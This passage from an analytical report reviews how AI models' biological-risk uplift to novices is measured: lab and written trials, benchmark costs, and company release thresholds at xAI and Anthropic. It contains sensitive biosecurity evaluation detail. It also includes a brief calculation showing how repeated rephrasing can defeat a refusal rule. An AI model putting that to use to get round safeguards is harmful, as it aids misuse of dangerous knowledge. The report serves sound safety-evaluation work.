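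Neither reading fits all the evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI kept running question sets but did not treat the results as decisive, and SecureBio was also building longer tests in which models use software to carry out biological work. The question-set format may have survived only because it is cheap to run. If so, keeping it alongside more expensive tests was not a mistake in Liebowitz and Margolis's sense. The lock-in reading is stronger outside the companies, because forecasters and journalists could not see Deloitte's rubric or question the red-teamers, but they could repeat that o3 had outscored 94 percent of virologists.

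## Trials with novices on paper and in the laboratory, 2025 to 2026

No novices took part in the Virology Capabilities Test, and Anthropic's planning trial had only eight to ten people in each group, all working on paper. Two larger studies of novices, published in February 2026, appear to conflict. Scale AI and SecureBio found that novices with AI models answered hard biology questions far more accurately than novices with only the internet. Active Site, a research non-profit, gave novices eight weeks in a laboratory and found that those with AI models completed the main sequence of tasks no more often than those without.

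### Eight weeks in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the Active Site trial, the largest public one of its kind. Active Site recruited 153 people from the Boston area who had at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The trial ran from late June to late August 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions.

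The models ran without their safety filters, so the trial tested the models' knowledge more directly than RAND's trial had. Active Site chose them for their scores on ProtocolQA, Cloning Scenarios and the VCT. All participants had four hours of training in chatbot use before learning which group they were in. Active Site blocked chatbots and AI search summaries for the internet group. Neither group could email or message anyone for advice.

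The trial had five tasks. A warm-up tested whether participants could measure small volumes of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The last task was measuring an amount of RNA. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

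Participants knew whether they had a chatbot, but the people judging their work did not. Two couriers collected the samples under code numbers, and staff mixed samples from both groups before assessing them. The analysts wrote their code before they learned who was in which group. Active Site had also registered one main outcome in advance, completion of all three core tasks, the kind of commitment Marcus had wanted from OpenAI in 2024.

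### What the novices achieved

Four participants who had AI models completed the core sequence, compared with five who did not have them. The percentages for individual tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain summary of the trial.

| Task | With models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
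| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The cell culture task gave the best evidence that models helped. Participants with models succeeded more often, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059), and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant, with success rates of 80 percent with models and 62.5 percent without. That comparison is weaker evidence because people who stay to the end are no longer a random sample. Hong and colleagues also did not correct for testing several tasks, because they held that each task measured a separate skill.

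The gap in virus production is harder to interpret, since participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt it. Among those who got that far, 14 of the 53 people with models (26 percent) produced the virus, compared with 9 of the 42 in the internet group (21 percent). Much of the models' apparent advantage in virus production may therefore have come from cell culture.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing how low the success rates were. In outline, it estimates

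log-odds of success = ease of the task + skill of the participant + effect of model access on that task

and treats the five effects as variations around a common average. Tasks with many successes therefore help to estimate the effect on tasks with few. For a typical task of this kind, the result was a success rate 1.42 times as high with models as without, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. On this estimate, a task that 10 percent of novices could do with the internet would be within reach of about 14 percent with a model, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 26. The analysis puts the probability that models help at all at about 85 percent.

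Participants with models also got further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and every step except the last one in molecular cloning was completed by a larger share of the group with models than of the group without. (Active Site counts 16 of 17, presumably because it divides the tasks differently.) This is weaker evidence than the same result from 22 independent tests would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, and some steps only record that a person had started. Under a statistical model that allows for this dependence, the probability that access to AI helped people advance was between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task.

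### What the trial could have missed

The main result does not prove that the models had no effect. Active Site had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the group with models to complete the core sequence. At those rates, 75 people in each group would have given it a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference. Only nine people completed the sequence, five in the internet group and four in the group with models.

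Hong and colleagues calculated how likely a trial with so few successes was to detect an effect. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. Doubling the internet group's odds would raise its success rate from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent, and the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size. It had a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise the success rate to about 17 percent.

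The trial's 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in completion rates runs from about 10 percentage points worse with models to 7 points better, which excludes a gain close to the 22 points that Active Site had planned for. But a 7-point gain would still roughly double the number of novices who finish. Whether that is reassuring depends on how many people would try and how much harm one success could do, neither of which a laboratory trial can measure.

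Hong and colleagues list other limits. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. The cloning task was simpler than real cloning. These simplifications would make the trial easier than a real attempt, but the eight-week limit made it harder. The trial used models from mid-2025, with GPT-5 available only for the last two weeks, and specialised biology tools have since reduced some kinds of error. For these reasons, they warn against using the result to estimate the worst that leading models could do.

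### Three smaller laboratory studies

Other laboratory studies are too small or too short to settle the matter. The best documented is a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). Ten employees with no laboratory experience spent about three days trying to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein. Five could use the internet, and the other five could use both the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, three of the five with the model succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur by chance about one time in four.

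Participants who failed could try again. Romero-Severson and colleagues give the final totals as four out of five with the model and three out of five without, but they mention only one further success in the internet group, which would bring that group's total to two. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so even the correct totals would overstate what novices can do alone. In an early version of the test, a chatbot that could see and speak repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had no such button.

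The pilot was mainly meant to test whether such a study was feasible. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), a newsletter item on the partnership with OpenAI, describes the findings as showing ways in which AI can raise novices' skills, which a study of ten people cannot establish. Romero-Severson and colleagues were more careful, calling the results consistent with uplift. They also argued that people vary too much for formal significance tests to make much sense in these studies, and that researchers should record in detail where and why participants fail. The Active Site trial partly supports them, since its step-by-step records have been more informative than its main test. But it took random assignment and a large control group to learn that about 7 percent of novices could complete the core tasks without AI.

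Hong and colleagues also cite laboratory work by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but give no results from either. They say only that earlier hands-on studies were rare, and were either short or limited to ten or fewer participants.

### Novices with the questions in front of them

Scale AI and SecureBio studied the narrower question of how much models help novices with the kind of test that companies give to the models themselves. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a written-task trial with two separate cohorts. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered questions over two months, alternating between access to models and access to only the internet, so each person served as their own comparison. Another 47 people, with scientific backgrounds and some programming experience, mostly did one long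 task each, with or without models.

The study used eight sets of tasks:

- four tests from SecureBio: the VCT, the Human Pathogen and Molecular Biology Capabilities Tests, and World-Class Biology;
- LAB-Bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions;
- two sets of long tasks, one on virology and one on biological work that requires programming.

Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and those given models could use several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Participants with models did better than those without on seven of the eight sets. On the VCT they scored 27.7 percent, against 5.1 percent without models and 22.2 percent for experts. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test they scored 41.3 percent, against 10.4 percent without models and 31.0 percent for experts. Experts outscored participants with models on only one of the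 four sets that had an expert score, the molecular biology test.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate overall, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Participants without models were right about 5 percent of the time, which is odds of about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, or a success rate of about 18 percent, close to the "over 17%" in the paper. Accuracy was therefore about three and a half times as high with models. This is still a large effect, though these participants got more than four in five answers wrong.

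The long virology task was the only set where models did not help. People with models scored 53.4 percent, and those without them scored 58.2 percent. Zhang and colleagues think this is because everyone had received the key scientific paper, which left little for a model to find. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so the result is only suggestive.

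Models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2 percent, while novices using them scored 25.3 percent. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 60.5 and 42.2 percent. On Humanity's Last Exam, novices using models scored higher, with 27.8 percent compared with 21.1 percent for the best model alone, but a few participants had found some of the exam's questions published in full online.

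The sample limits how far these results generalize. Ten people provided all the answers to the six question sets, and some had experience testing models or writing prompts, so they may have been novices in biology but not in using AI. Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6 percent of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. Most of these participants wrote nothing about difficulty in their notes, and many of the questions may not have triggered a safeguard.

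### Why the help did not carry over

The two trials measured different things. In the written-task trial, participants only had to submit an answer, which a model could supply. In the laboratory trial, participants had to turn advice into physical work over several weeks, and one uncorrected mistake could spoil everything that followed. The core sequence also required success at three tasks, so help with one was not enough. The models' largest measured benefit was in cell culture, but most participants who succeeded at that task failed at cloning.

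Novices also have trouble noticing when a model is wrong. An expert can discard a bad suggestion or ask a sharper question, while a beginner may not know that anything is missing. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, when participants with models said they were completely certain of an answer, they were right only about 45 percent of the time. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, because the models' answers to those questions were usually better than their own. Deferring to wrong advice is more dangerous in a laboratory.

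That seems to have happened often in the cloning task. Active Site's planners had expected models to raise the success rate there from 58.5 to 85.5 percent, the largest gain they assumed for any core task. Instead, participants with models asked for materials sooner than the others but were about as likely to ask for the right ones. Hong and colleagues found that the models frequently produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong supplies.

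SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' chat logs and notebooks. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report that the original records had made the planning look better than it was. Of the 60 people with models who requested materials, 56 appeared to have chosen correctly, but many of them had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces, and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. The other 29 had plans that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

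The success rate at the bench was therefore 12 out of 29, or 41 percent, rather than the 21 percent the original records implied. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the other 31 would have failed at the bench anyway. People who planned well may also have worked more carefully, which would make 41 percent too high for the whole group. But choosing the DNA required only reading and analysis, which models ought to be good at, so lack of manual skill cannot explain all the failures.

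Some participants probably got less from the models than they could have. Their use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (word fragments), and 40 percent never uploaded a picture, even though many laboratory problems are easier to show than to describe. Neither heavier use nor uploading more pictures predicted success at cell culture, though better training for participants might still have helped.

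### The argument over tacit knowledge

Sceptics of AI-related biological risk often argue that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which a chatbot cannot pass on. Some of the Active Site evidence fits this view. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because watching someone work with cells teaches things that text does not. The people using the models also lost confidence in them, while the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped.

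The most direct reply comes from Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an essay by SecureBio scientists. They argue that the term lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn:

| Skill | Time to learn, by their estimate |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
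| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no manual covers | Years |

Jia and colleagues think that basic skills are enough for the simplest kinds of misuse, and that inexperience is therefore a weak defence. They point to the 131,500 biology degrees that American universities awarded in 2022 and to the thousands of students who enter an annual biological engineering competition. This shows that many people can learn laboratory work, but nearly all of them had teachers. The question at issue is whether a model can replace a teacher for someone working alone.

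The trial produced evidence for both sides. More than half of the internet group learned cell culture without a teacher, although it is a standard example of a skill learned from a mentor. Hong and colleagues called this much higher than expected, even though their sample-size calculation had assumed 53 percent. But about 94 percent of all participants failed to complete the core sequence. They had 156 hours, or roughly four weeks of full-time work, which is at the short end of what Jia and colleagues think a beginner needs to follow a procedure reliably. The result is therefore compatible with Jia and colleagues' estimates, and a longer trial would test them better.

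Their distinction also affects how VCT results might be interpreted. The test's questions are mostly about experiments that have gone wrong, which puts them near the bottom of the table, among the abilities that take people years to acquire. If expert judgement is the real obstacle, a model that can supply it matters more than the objection about manual skill suggests. But a novice first has to get far enough to have an informative failure, then describe it well enough for the model to diagnose. In the VCT, experts did both in advance when they wrote the questions.

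### Reading a score after the trials

Active Site chose its models partly for their scores on public question sets, including one about cloning, but people who used the models did no better at cloning than people with a search engine. There is therefore no basis for converting a high score into an expected success rate for novices. The trial does not make a low score less reassuring.

Experts overestimated how much high-scoring models would help beginners, at least in 2025. Before learning the results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues gave median predictions of 12 percent success with the internet alone and 27 percent with models. Virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30 and 40 percent. The 2025 panel had also underestimated how fast VCT scores would rise, expecting high scores years later than they came.

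After learning the result, the forecasters in the follow-up lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They would raise it to 0.7 percent if a repeat trial found 25 percent success with models and 5 percent without. That is less than half the 1.5 percent that the 2025 panel gave for a high VCT score. Forecasters may have become less easily alarmed after seeing how little a score could mean in practice, although the two panels are only loosely comparable.

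Trials can mislead too, so it would be a mistake to dismiss the benchmark scores. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote in a post for the AI evaluation group METR (2026) that the trial may have understated what models can do in the real world, because people need time to learn how to use them and developers need time to build tools around them. He still thought that current risk was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks. He proposed running laboratory trials regularly to check what the scores mean, and continuing to use automated tests for models released between trials.

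The trial's findings also apply only to novices. Righetti pointed out that it would be much harder to test whether models help expert teams with new designs, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define. There are hints that the results could differ for experts. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 devised changes that made a cloning procedure 79 times as efficient. This was not an uplift trial, but it involved the same kind of work in which Active Site's novices got no measurable benefit from models.

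Newer models may also have narrowed the gap for novices. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious cloning mistakes that earlier models made, and that they handle badly written requests better. The forecasters expected only a small change. Their median prediction for people with models was a 7 percent success rate if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. The reanalysis gives some reason to expect a larger change, but it does not show that better advice would lead novices to complete more experiments. Writing in November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues left the measurement of uplift from newer models to future studies.

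Test builders have meanwhile tried to make automated tests more like laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published the same day as the reanalysis, introduces BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 tasks in which models interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI argues that earlier tests relied on clean charts and images selected for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. The raw data are closer to what a novice would see at the bench, but the test measures only how well the model interprets them. In the Active Site trial, a person also had to produce the result, recognise that it needed explaining and decide what to show the model.

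## Whether question sets took the place of laboratory trials

Building a question set does not always cost less than running a laboratory trial. In a post for METR, Luca Righetti puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. These figures weaken the claim that question sets crowded out trials because they were much cheaper. The bigger difference is that a trial needs new participants for every new model.

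### What each kind of test costs

The LAB-Bench figure is probably too high. It matches a two-year, $2,946,250 grant that Good Ventures made to FutureHouse, starting in March 2024, on the recommendation of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (*FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development*). FutureHouse released LAB-Bench four months into the grant, so the money may also have paid for later work. Even so, in the month WMDP came out, Good Ventures committed more to biology question sets than the largest public laboratory trial would later cost.

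Righetti argues that question sets also cost more than they seem to. They lose much of their value once models outscore experts, which now takes only months, so their yearly cost is closer to that of a trial. That comparison is fair for a funder, but a company with a launch date is choosing between a question set that somebody else has already paid for and a trial that does not yet exist.

He adds that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so giving participants another model is straightforward, but measuring that model's separate effect is harder. Active Site's participants switched freely between three companies' models, so the trial gives one estimate for all of them together. Separate results would require about 300 people, with 75 for each company and 75 in a shared internet-only group. Active Site recruited about half that many.

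Detecting a modest effect would cost even more. A trial would need about 435 people in each group to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success from the internet group's 6.6 percent, based on the standard formula for comparing two proportions. Active Site spent about $12,400 per participant, so a trial with 870 people would cost nearly $11 million at the same rate. The actual cost might be lower, because some expenses, such as design and ethics approval, barely grow with the number of participants.

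Expert red-teaming can be cheaper than building a question set. At the $100 an hour that Walsh reported for OpenAI's experts in 2024, the 150 hours in Anthropic's 2023 exercise would cost $15,000. The seven experts who tested ChatGPT agent for three to five hours each would have cost at most $3,500. These sums leave out preparation, security and the companies' own staff, and other specialists may charge more. But they suggest that companies had little financial reason to replace red-teaming with question sets. Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon all still used red-teaming in 2025.

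Prices for closed evaluations are harder to find. SecureBio reports that it licenses its tests to several leading AI companies and does contract work for the US and EU governments, but gives no amounts.

### Who paid

The Frontier Model Forum funded question sets as well as the laboratory trial. In June 2025 it announced that it had supported, through the AI Safety Fund, the VCT and a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. It also announced that it and Sentinel Bio were paying for a large wet-lab study, which became the Active Site trial. The David and Lucile Packard Foundation contributed to both the trial and the fund.

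| Test | Cost to build or run | Known funders | To test the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | About $0.4 million | AI Safety Fund | Run the questions again |
| LAB-Bench | Up to $2.9 million | Good Ventures | Run the questions again |
| Active Site trial | $1.9 million | Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio, Packard Foundation | Recruit new participants |

Extending a question set can be cheap too. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records a $37,000 grant in March 2025 to measure how a group of experts performed on the VCT. The same amount would have paid for three of Active Site's participants.

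The AI Safety Fund's rules made it easier to fund question sets than laboratory trials. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors supported the fund, which began in late 2023 and had more than $10 million. Its *RFP* (2024), a call for biosecurity proposals, invited benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies, but limited each project to $600,000 and one year. The Active Site trial cost three times that limit and took four people more than a year.

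The next round of grants followed the same pattern. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that shared over $5 million and were chosen from more than 100 proposals. Judging by their titles, the biology projects include benchmarks from FutureHouse, tests of AI agents from SecureBio and automated red-teaming from the company Faculty. Only two titles mention comparing people with and without AI or measuring human uplift. One is about cybersecurity, and the other, on "ICS", is probably about industrial control systems.

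A funding limit that suits software projects is enough to exclude a large laboratory study, even if nobody at the fund thought that question sets made trials unnecessary. The limit did not stop the Active Site trial, the one large trial known to have needed more money, because the Forum paid for it separately.

Philanthropists could have afforded more trials. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, says in its *Request for Proposals* that its biosecurity team expects to direct more than $100 million in a single year. The Active Site trial cost less than 2 percent of that. Government funding is less secure. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that proposed budget cuts threaten the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. If those cuts reduced government testing, the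 reduction would not be evidence that question sets had crowded out laboratory trials.

### Eight weeks in the laboratory and six months to publication

Active Site's participants worked in the laboratory from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results on 18 February 2026. The laboratory work took only about a quarter of the time between the first session and publication. Security review may explain some of the delay, because the Forum had said that an independent advisory board would review the results and decide when to release them.

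Righetti counts four frontier model launches during the eight weeks of laboratory work. Participants gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, with five days remaining. The paper's reference list also includes Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, which came out after the laboratory work ended. That makes at least seven new models between the first session and publication, not counting others missing from the list, such as Claude Opus 4.5.

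According to Righetti, companies usually have between a few days and a few weeks from the end of training to the planned release. A laboratory trial that takes longer cannot inform the release decision unless the company delays the launch. Such a trial can still show how well a given set of benchmark scores predicts performance in a laboratory, and how many novices succeed without AI. It can also lead a company to strengthen the safeguards on a model it has already released.

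Righetti proposes regular trials about twice a year, which would cost $3.8 million annually at Active Site's price. He acknowledges that the plan depends on being able to reverse a release. A company can tighten safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that people have already downloaded.

Changes in how people use AI also make a trial's results go out of date. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. One pointed out that a study measures how well people use a model now, but a safety decision depends on how well they will use it after years of practice. Another expected that repeating a study six months later would give different results even with the same participants, because they would be more familiar with chatbots. If researchers saved money by reusing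 an old internet-only group's results in a new trial, they couldn't separate the effect of better models from the effect of changes in people.

Models can also change during a trial. One interviewee working on a cybersecurity study noticed the same model starting to refuse more requests. Active Site added new models as they came out, so its result applies to access to a changing collection of models. Question sets avoid most of these problems. Another interviewee said of uplift studies, "It's not a static benchmark that you can just re-run".

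### The case for substitution

In its July 2025 count, the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with a published human uplift trial, but not OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. Public question sets were common in the leading companies' reports by then, so the count seems to support the idea that question sets had replaced trials.

The evidence that question sets replaced trials is weaker company by company. Ho and Berg found no published biological testing of any kind at xAI or DeepSeek, so question sets are very unlikely to have replaced trials there. Meta ran an uplift trial on Llama 3, but for Llama 4 it mentioned only red-teaming and gave no question-set scores. Google DeepMind relied mostly on benchmarks, but it had no earlier published trial that they could have replaced.

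OpenAI fits the claim best. It ran a trial with GPT-4 before public weapons question sets existed, then used question sets for later models and published no comparable trial of those models. Ho and Berg also noticed that OpenAI's biological-risk section for o3 and o4-mini was much shorter than those for o1 and o3-mini. But in January 2024 OpenAI already wanted to limit trials with human participants because of what the participants might learn. It had also not given up on human studies, since it worked with Los Alamos on the laboratory pilot.

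The institute's count also left out work in progress. The Active Site trial was under way in July 2025, with models from three of the seven companies. Hong and colleagues thank staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon for help with its design and operations. A company that contributes to a shared trial may never list it in a model card, so a reader relying on model cards might conclude that a company had stopped running trials after it moved to shared ones.

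Righetti provides better evidence that question sets took the place of trials to a limited extent. He writes that until recently, companies could partly rule out danger by pointing to models' poor performance on biology benchmarks. He also thinks a study like Active Site's should have happened earlier. Low scores may therefore have given companies a reason to put off trials until early 2025, when models began to outperform experts.

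Putting off a trial for that reason can be sensible, and it fits WMDP's intended use as a first screen. But it would be a mistake to wait for high scores before starting work on a trial that takes more than a year to prepare. By the time Active Site had results, the models it had tested were no longer the newest.

### The case against

Expensive trials were rare before the question sets appeared. Before March 2024 there were two published trials with an internet-only group, both on paper, and no public wet-lab trial. There was more laboratory work after 2024, including the Los Alamos pilot, the Active Site trial and research by the UK government, so it does not appear to have been replaced by question sets.

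The UK government's work is only partly public. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the UK AI Security Institute used a real laboratory in a study of whether AI helps non-experts write workable protocols for recreating a virus. It also mentions internal studies of novices doing difficult laboratory tasks. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds tests comparing how well models and experts with doctorates write chemistry and biology protocols, but it reports only a sample of the institute's tasks.

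High scores on question sets were also a stated reason for the largest trial. Hong and colleagues begin with models' strong results on biology benchmarks and ask whether these results translate into help in a laboratory. Active Site compares the difference between scoring well and helping in a laboratory to that between memorising a driver's manual and being able to drive. Without published scores, the trial would have had a weaker case for funding, and its researchers would have needed another way to choose the models.

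Question sets can also be part of a human trial. Four of the tests that Zhang and colleagues used already had expert scores, so the researchers could compare novices with experts without recruiting a new panel. Some people worked on both question sets and laboratory trials. Two of the VCT's creators, Jasper Götting and Lennart Justen, sat on the three-person committee that decided which Active Site participants had attended enough sessions for a secondary analysis.

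AI companies have endorsed this combination in principle. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* recommends benchmarks to measure harmful knowledge, expert red-teaming to test whether a model can devise or assess threats, and uplift studies to test whether it helps non-experts. It advises companies to draw on several kinds of evidence, but says that nobody yet knows which combination is enough. It sets no minimum, so a company could agree with it and still run only question sets.

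### Other reasons for so few trials

Money alone does not explain the shortage, at least for trials the size of Active Site's. Righetti thinks the main obstacle is finding people who can run a complicated study well. Paskov and colleagues' experience supports him. They approached 53 experts, and in later rounds their interviewees mostly recommended names already on the list. Two of the paper's authors had also worked on the Active Site trial.

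Writing question sets could have crowded out laboratory trials by occupying people who would otherwise have run them. SecureBio's AI team tripled in size in 2025. But writing virology questions takes different skills from managing 153 beginners in a laboratory, and SecureBio staff helped with the Active Site trial.

Novices are easier to recruit than experts. Active Site wanted 160 people and recruited 153, even though they had to be available for eight weeks. Real attackers cannot be recruited, so researchers use students or professionals, whose motives and persistence may differ from those of attackers. Question sets avoid this difficulty only because they have no human participants.

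Limited space and safety rules make laboratory trials harder to run. Active Site ran separate morning and afternoon sessions because space and workstations were limited. It also needed approval from an ethics board and a biosafety committee. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that a safe task must use no hazardous materials and produce none if a beginner makes a likely mistake. They also recommend watching participants at all times.

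It is also difficult to make a laboratory task the right difficulty. A good task must resemble what an attacker would do, but be hard enough that few people succeed without AI. The Los Alamos task proved too easy, while Active Site's core sequence was so hard that the trial could detect only large effects. A test builder can try new questions on several models in an afternoon, but finding out that a laboratory task is too hard may take weeks.

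Some trials are kept private, so trials look rarer than they are. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 uplift studies, six of them mainly about biology. Nine were published, four were under review, and, for commercial or security reasons, the researchers did not expect to publish the other three. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the sample is probably a poor guide to how many trials companies run privately.

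These obstacles would exist without any question sets, and together they explain most of the shortage of trials. The effect of fast release schedules is harder to separate from the effect of question sets replacing trials. A company that must decide within weeks whether to launch a model needs a fast test, such as a question set. Without question sets, it might have delayed the launch to run a trial, but it seems more likely that it would have relied on red-teaming and its own judgement.

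### What would settle the question

Company budgets would be the most useful evidence. If a company spent less on trials and red-teaming after 2024 and more on automated tests, while its other circumstances changed little, the case that the tests crowded out the other work would be much stronger. A trial plan that managers cancelled because they considered a benchmark sufficient would be more direct evidence, as would records of staff moving from trials or red-teaming to automated tests. No such budget, cancelled plan or staffing record has come to light.

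Without that evidence, the record supports a possible delay in laboratory trials, but not their replacement by question sets. Comparing chemistry with biology gives weak evidence against replacement. WMDP has about a third as many chemistry questions as biology questions, and the VCT has no chemical counterpart of similar standing. If question sets displaced trials, chemistry should have had more room for trials. Yet the large public wet-lab trial was in biology, and Active Site mentions chemical synthesis only as a skill that future studies could cover. The evidence is weak because chemistry also gets less attention and money.

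## How company risk decisions came to differ, 2025 to 2026

By August 2025, Anthropic and xAI, the developer of Grok, had each reported that a model beat the average virologist on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). They used such results differently when deciding what was safe to release. xAI first proposed limits on its models' scores on public question sets, then dropped the limits but kept publishing the scores. Anthropic relied increasingly on specialists' judgement as its models became too capable for its automated tests.

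### Score limits in a draft

In a February 2025 draft framework, xAI suggested limits for four public biology tests. It wrote each limit as "X%" with an example figure and left the actual limits to a later version.

| Test | Example limit | Reference score in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | 15% | 22.1% (experts), 35.4% (best models of January 2025) |
| WMDP biology | 65% | 82.2% (GPT-4) |
| ProtocolQA | 50% | 79% (experts) |
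| BioLP-bench | 20% | 38.4% (experts) |

The example limits were all well below the reference scores, but xAI was not promising to release only models weaker than GPT-4. It proposed the limits as a check on safeguards, so a knowledgeable model could pass by refusing to answer. If every refusal counts as a wrong answer, and the model refuses easy and hard questions alike, the share of questions it must refuse is

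share refused = 1 − limit / score without safeguards

A model with GPT-4's knowledge would have to refuse about 21 percent (1 − 65/82.2) of the WMDP biology questions. The best models of January 2025 would have to refuse about 58 percent of the VCT questions.

Such a rule would have been awkward to apply. WMDP's builders had already removed the questions they thought dangerous, so a model that refused a fifth of the rest would be withholding published science. xAI also wrote in the draft that Grok could answer risky requests if the information was easy to find online. WMDP's builders say that some of its biology topics consist mainly of such information, so a model could follow one part of the draft and break another. WMDP's original scoring would not have counted refusals.

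xAI suggested no limit for chemistry, although WMDP includes chemistry questions. It also left room to release a model that exceeded a limit if the expected benefits outweighed the risks. Still, no other company is known to have come so close to letting public question sets decide whether its safeguards were adequate. If xAI had adopted the limits, the lock-in claim would have had a strong example.

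### From test scores to refusals

Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported that xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, a document other leading companies treated as standard. xAI's finished framework and its system card for Grok 4 are both dated 20 August.

In the finished framework, xAI (2025) still listed the VCT, WMDP and BioLP-bench among the tests it used, but it set no limit on any of them. It would release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries from a private biology and chemistry set that xAI had built with SecureBio. xAI also installed filters to detect five critical steps towards a weapon, which it had identified with SecureBio, RAND and others.

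xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) shows what remained for the public sets to do. With safeguards removed, the version for software developers scored 87 percent on WMDP biology, 47 percent on BioLP-bench and 60 percent on the VCT questions that have no pictures. xAI called the last two results superhuman. It wrote that a high score meant greater capability, "not necessarily increased risk", and gave the model's strong biology and chemistry as its reason for adding filters. Public question sets therefore showed that safeguards were needed, and the private set measured whether they worked.

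This arrangement is more sensible than the one in the draft. It resembles the intended use of WMDP as a first screen, except that a high score led to filters instead of expert review. Filters may well be the more useful response if a company already accepts that its model is dangerous without them. But xAI then learns little about which kinds of help matter most, or whom the model would help.

How strict xAI's 1-in-20 rule is depends on how people behave. Suppose a model answers 5 percent of restricted requests, and someone tries 20 phrasings of the same request. If each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of success, the chance of getting at least one answer is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Real attempts are not independent, and a company can suspend an account that keeps trying. A weapons project would also need many different answers, and the user would have to extract each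 one separately. The rule doesn't account for persistence or for how useful each answer is.

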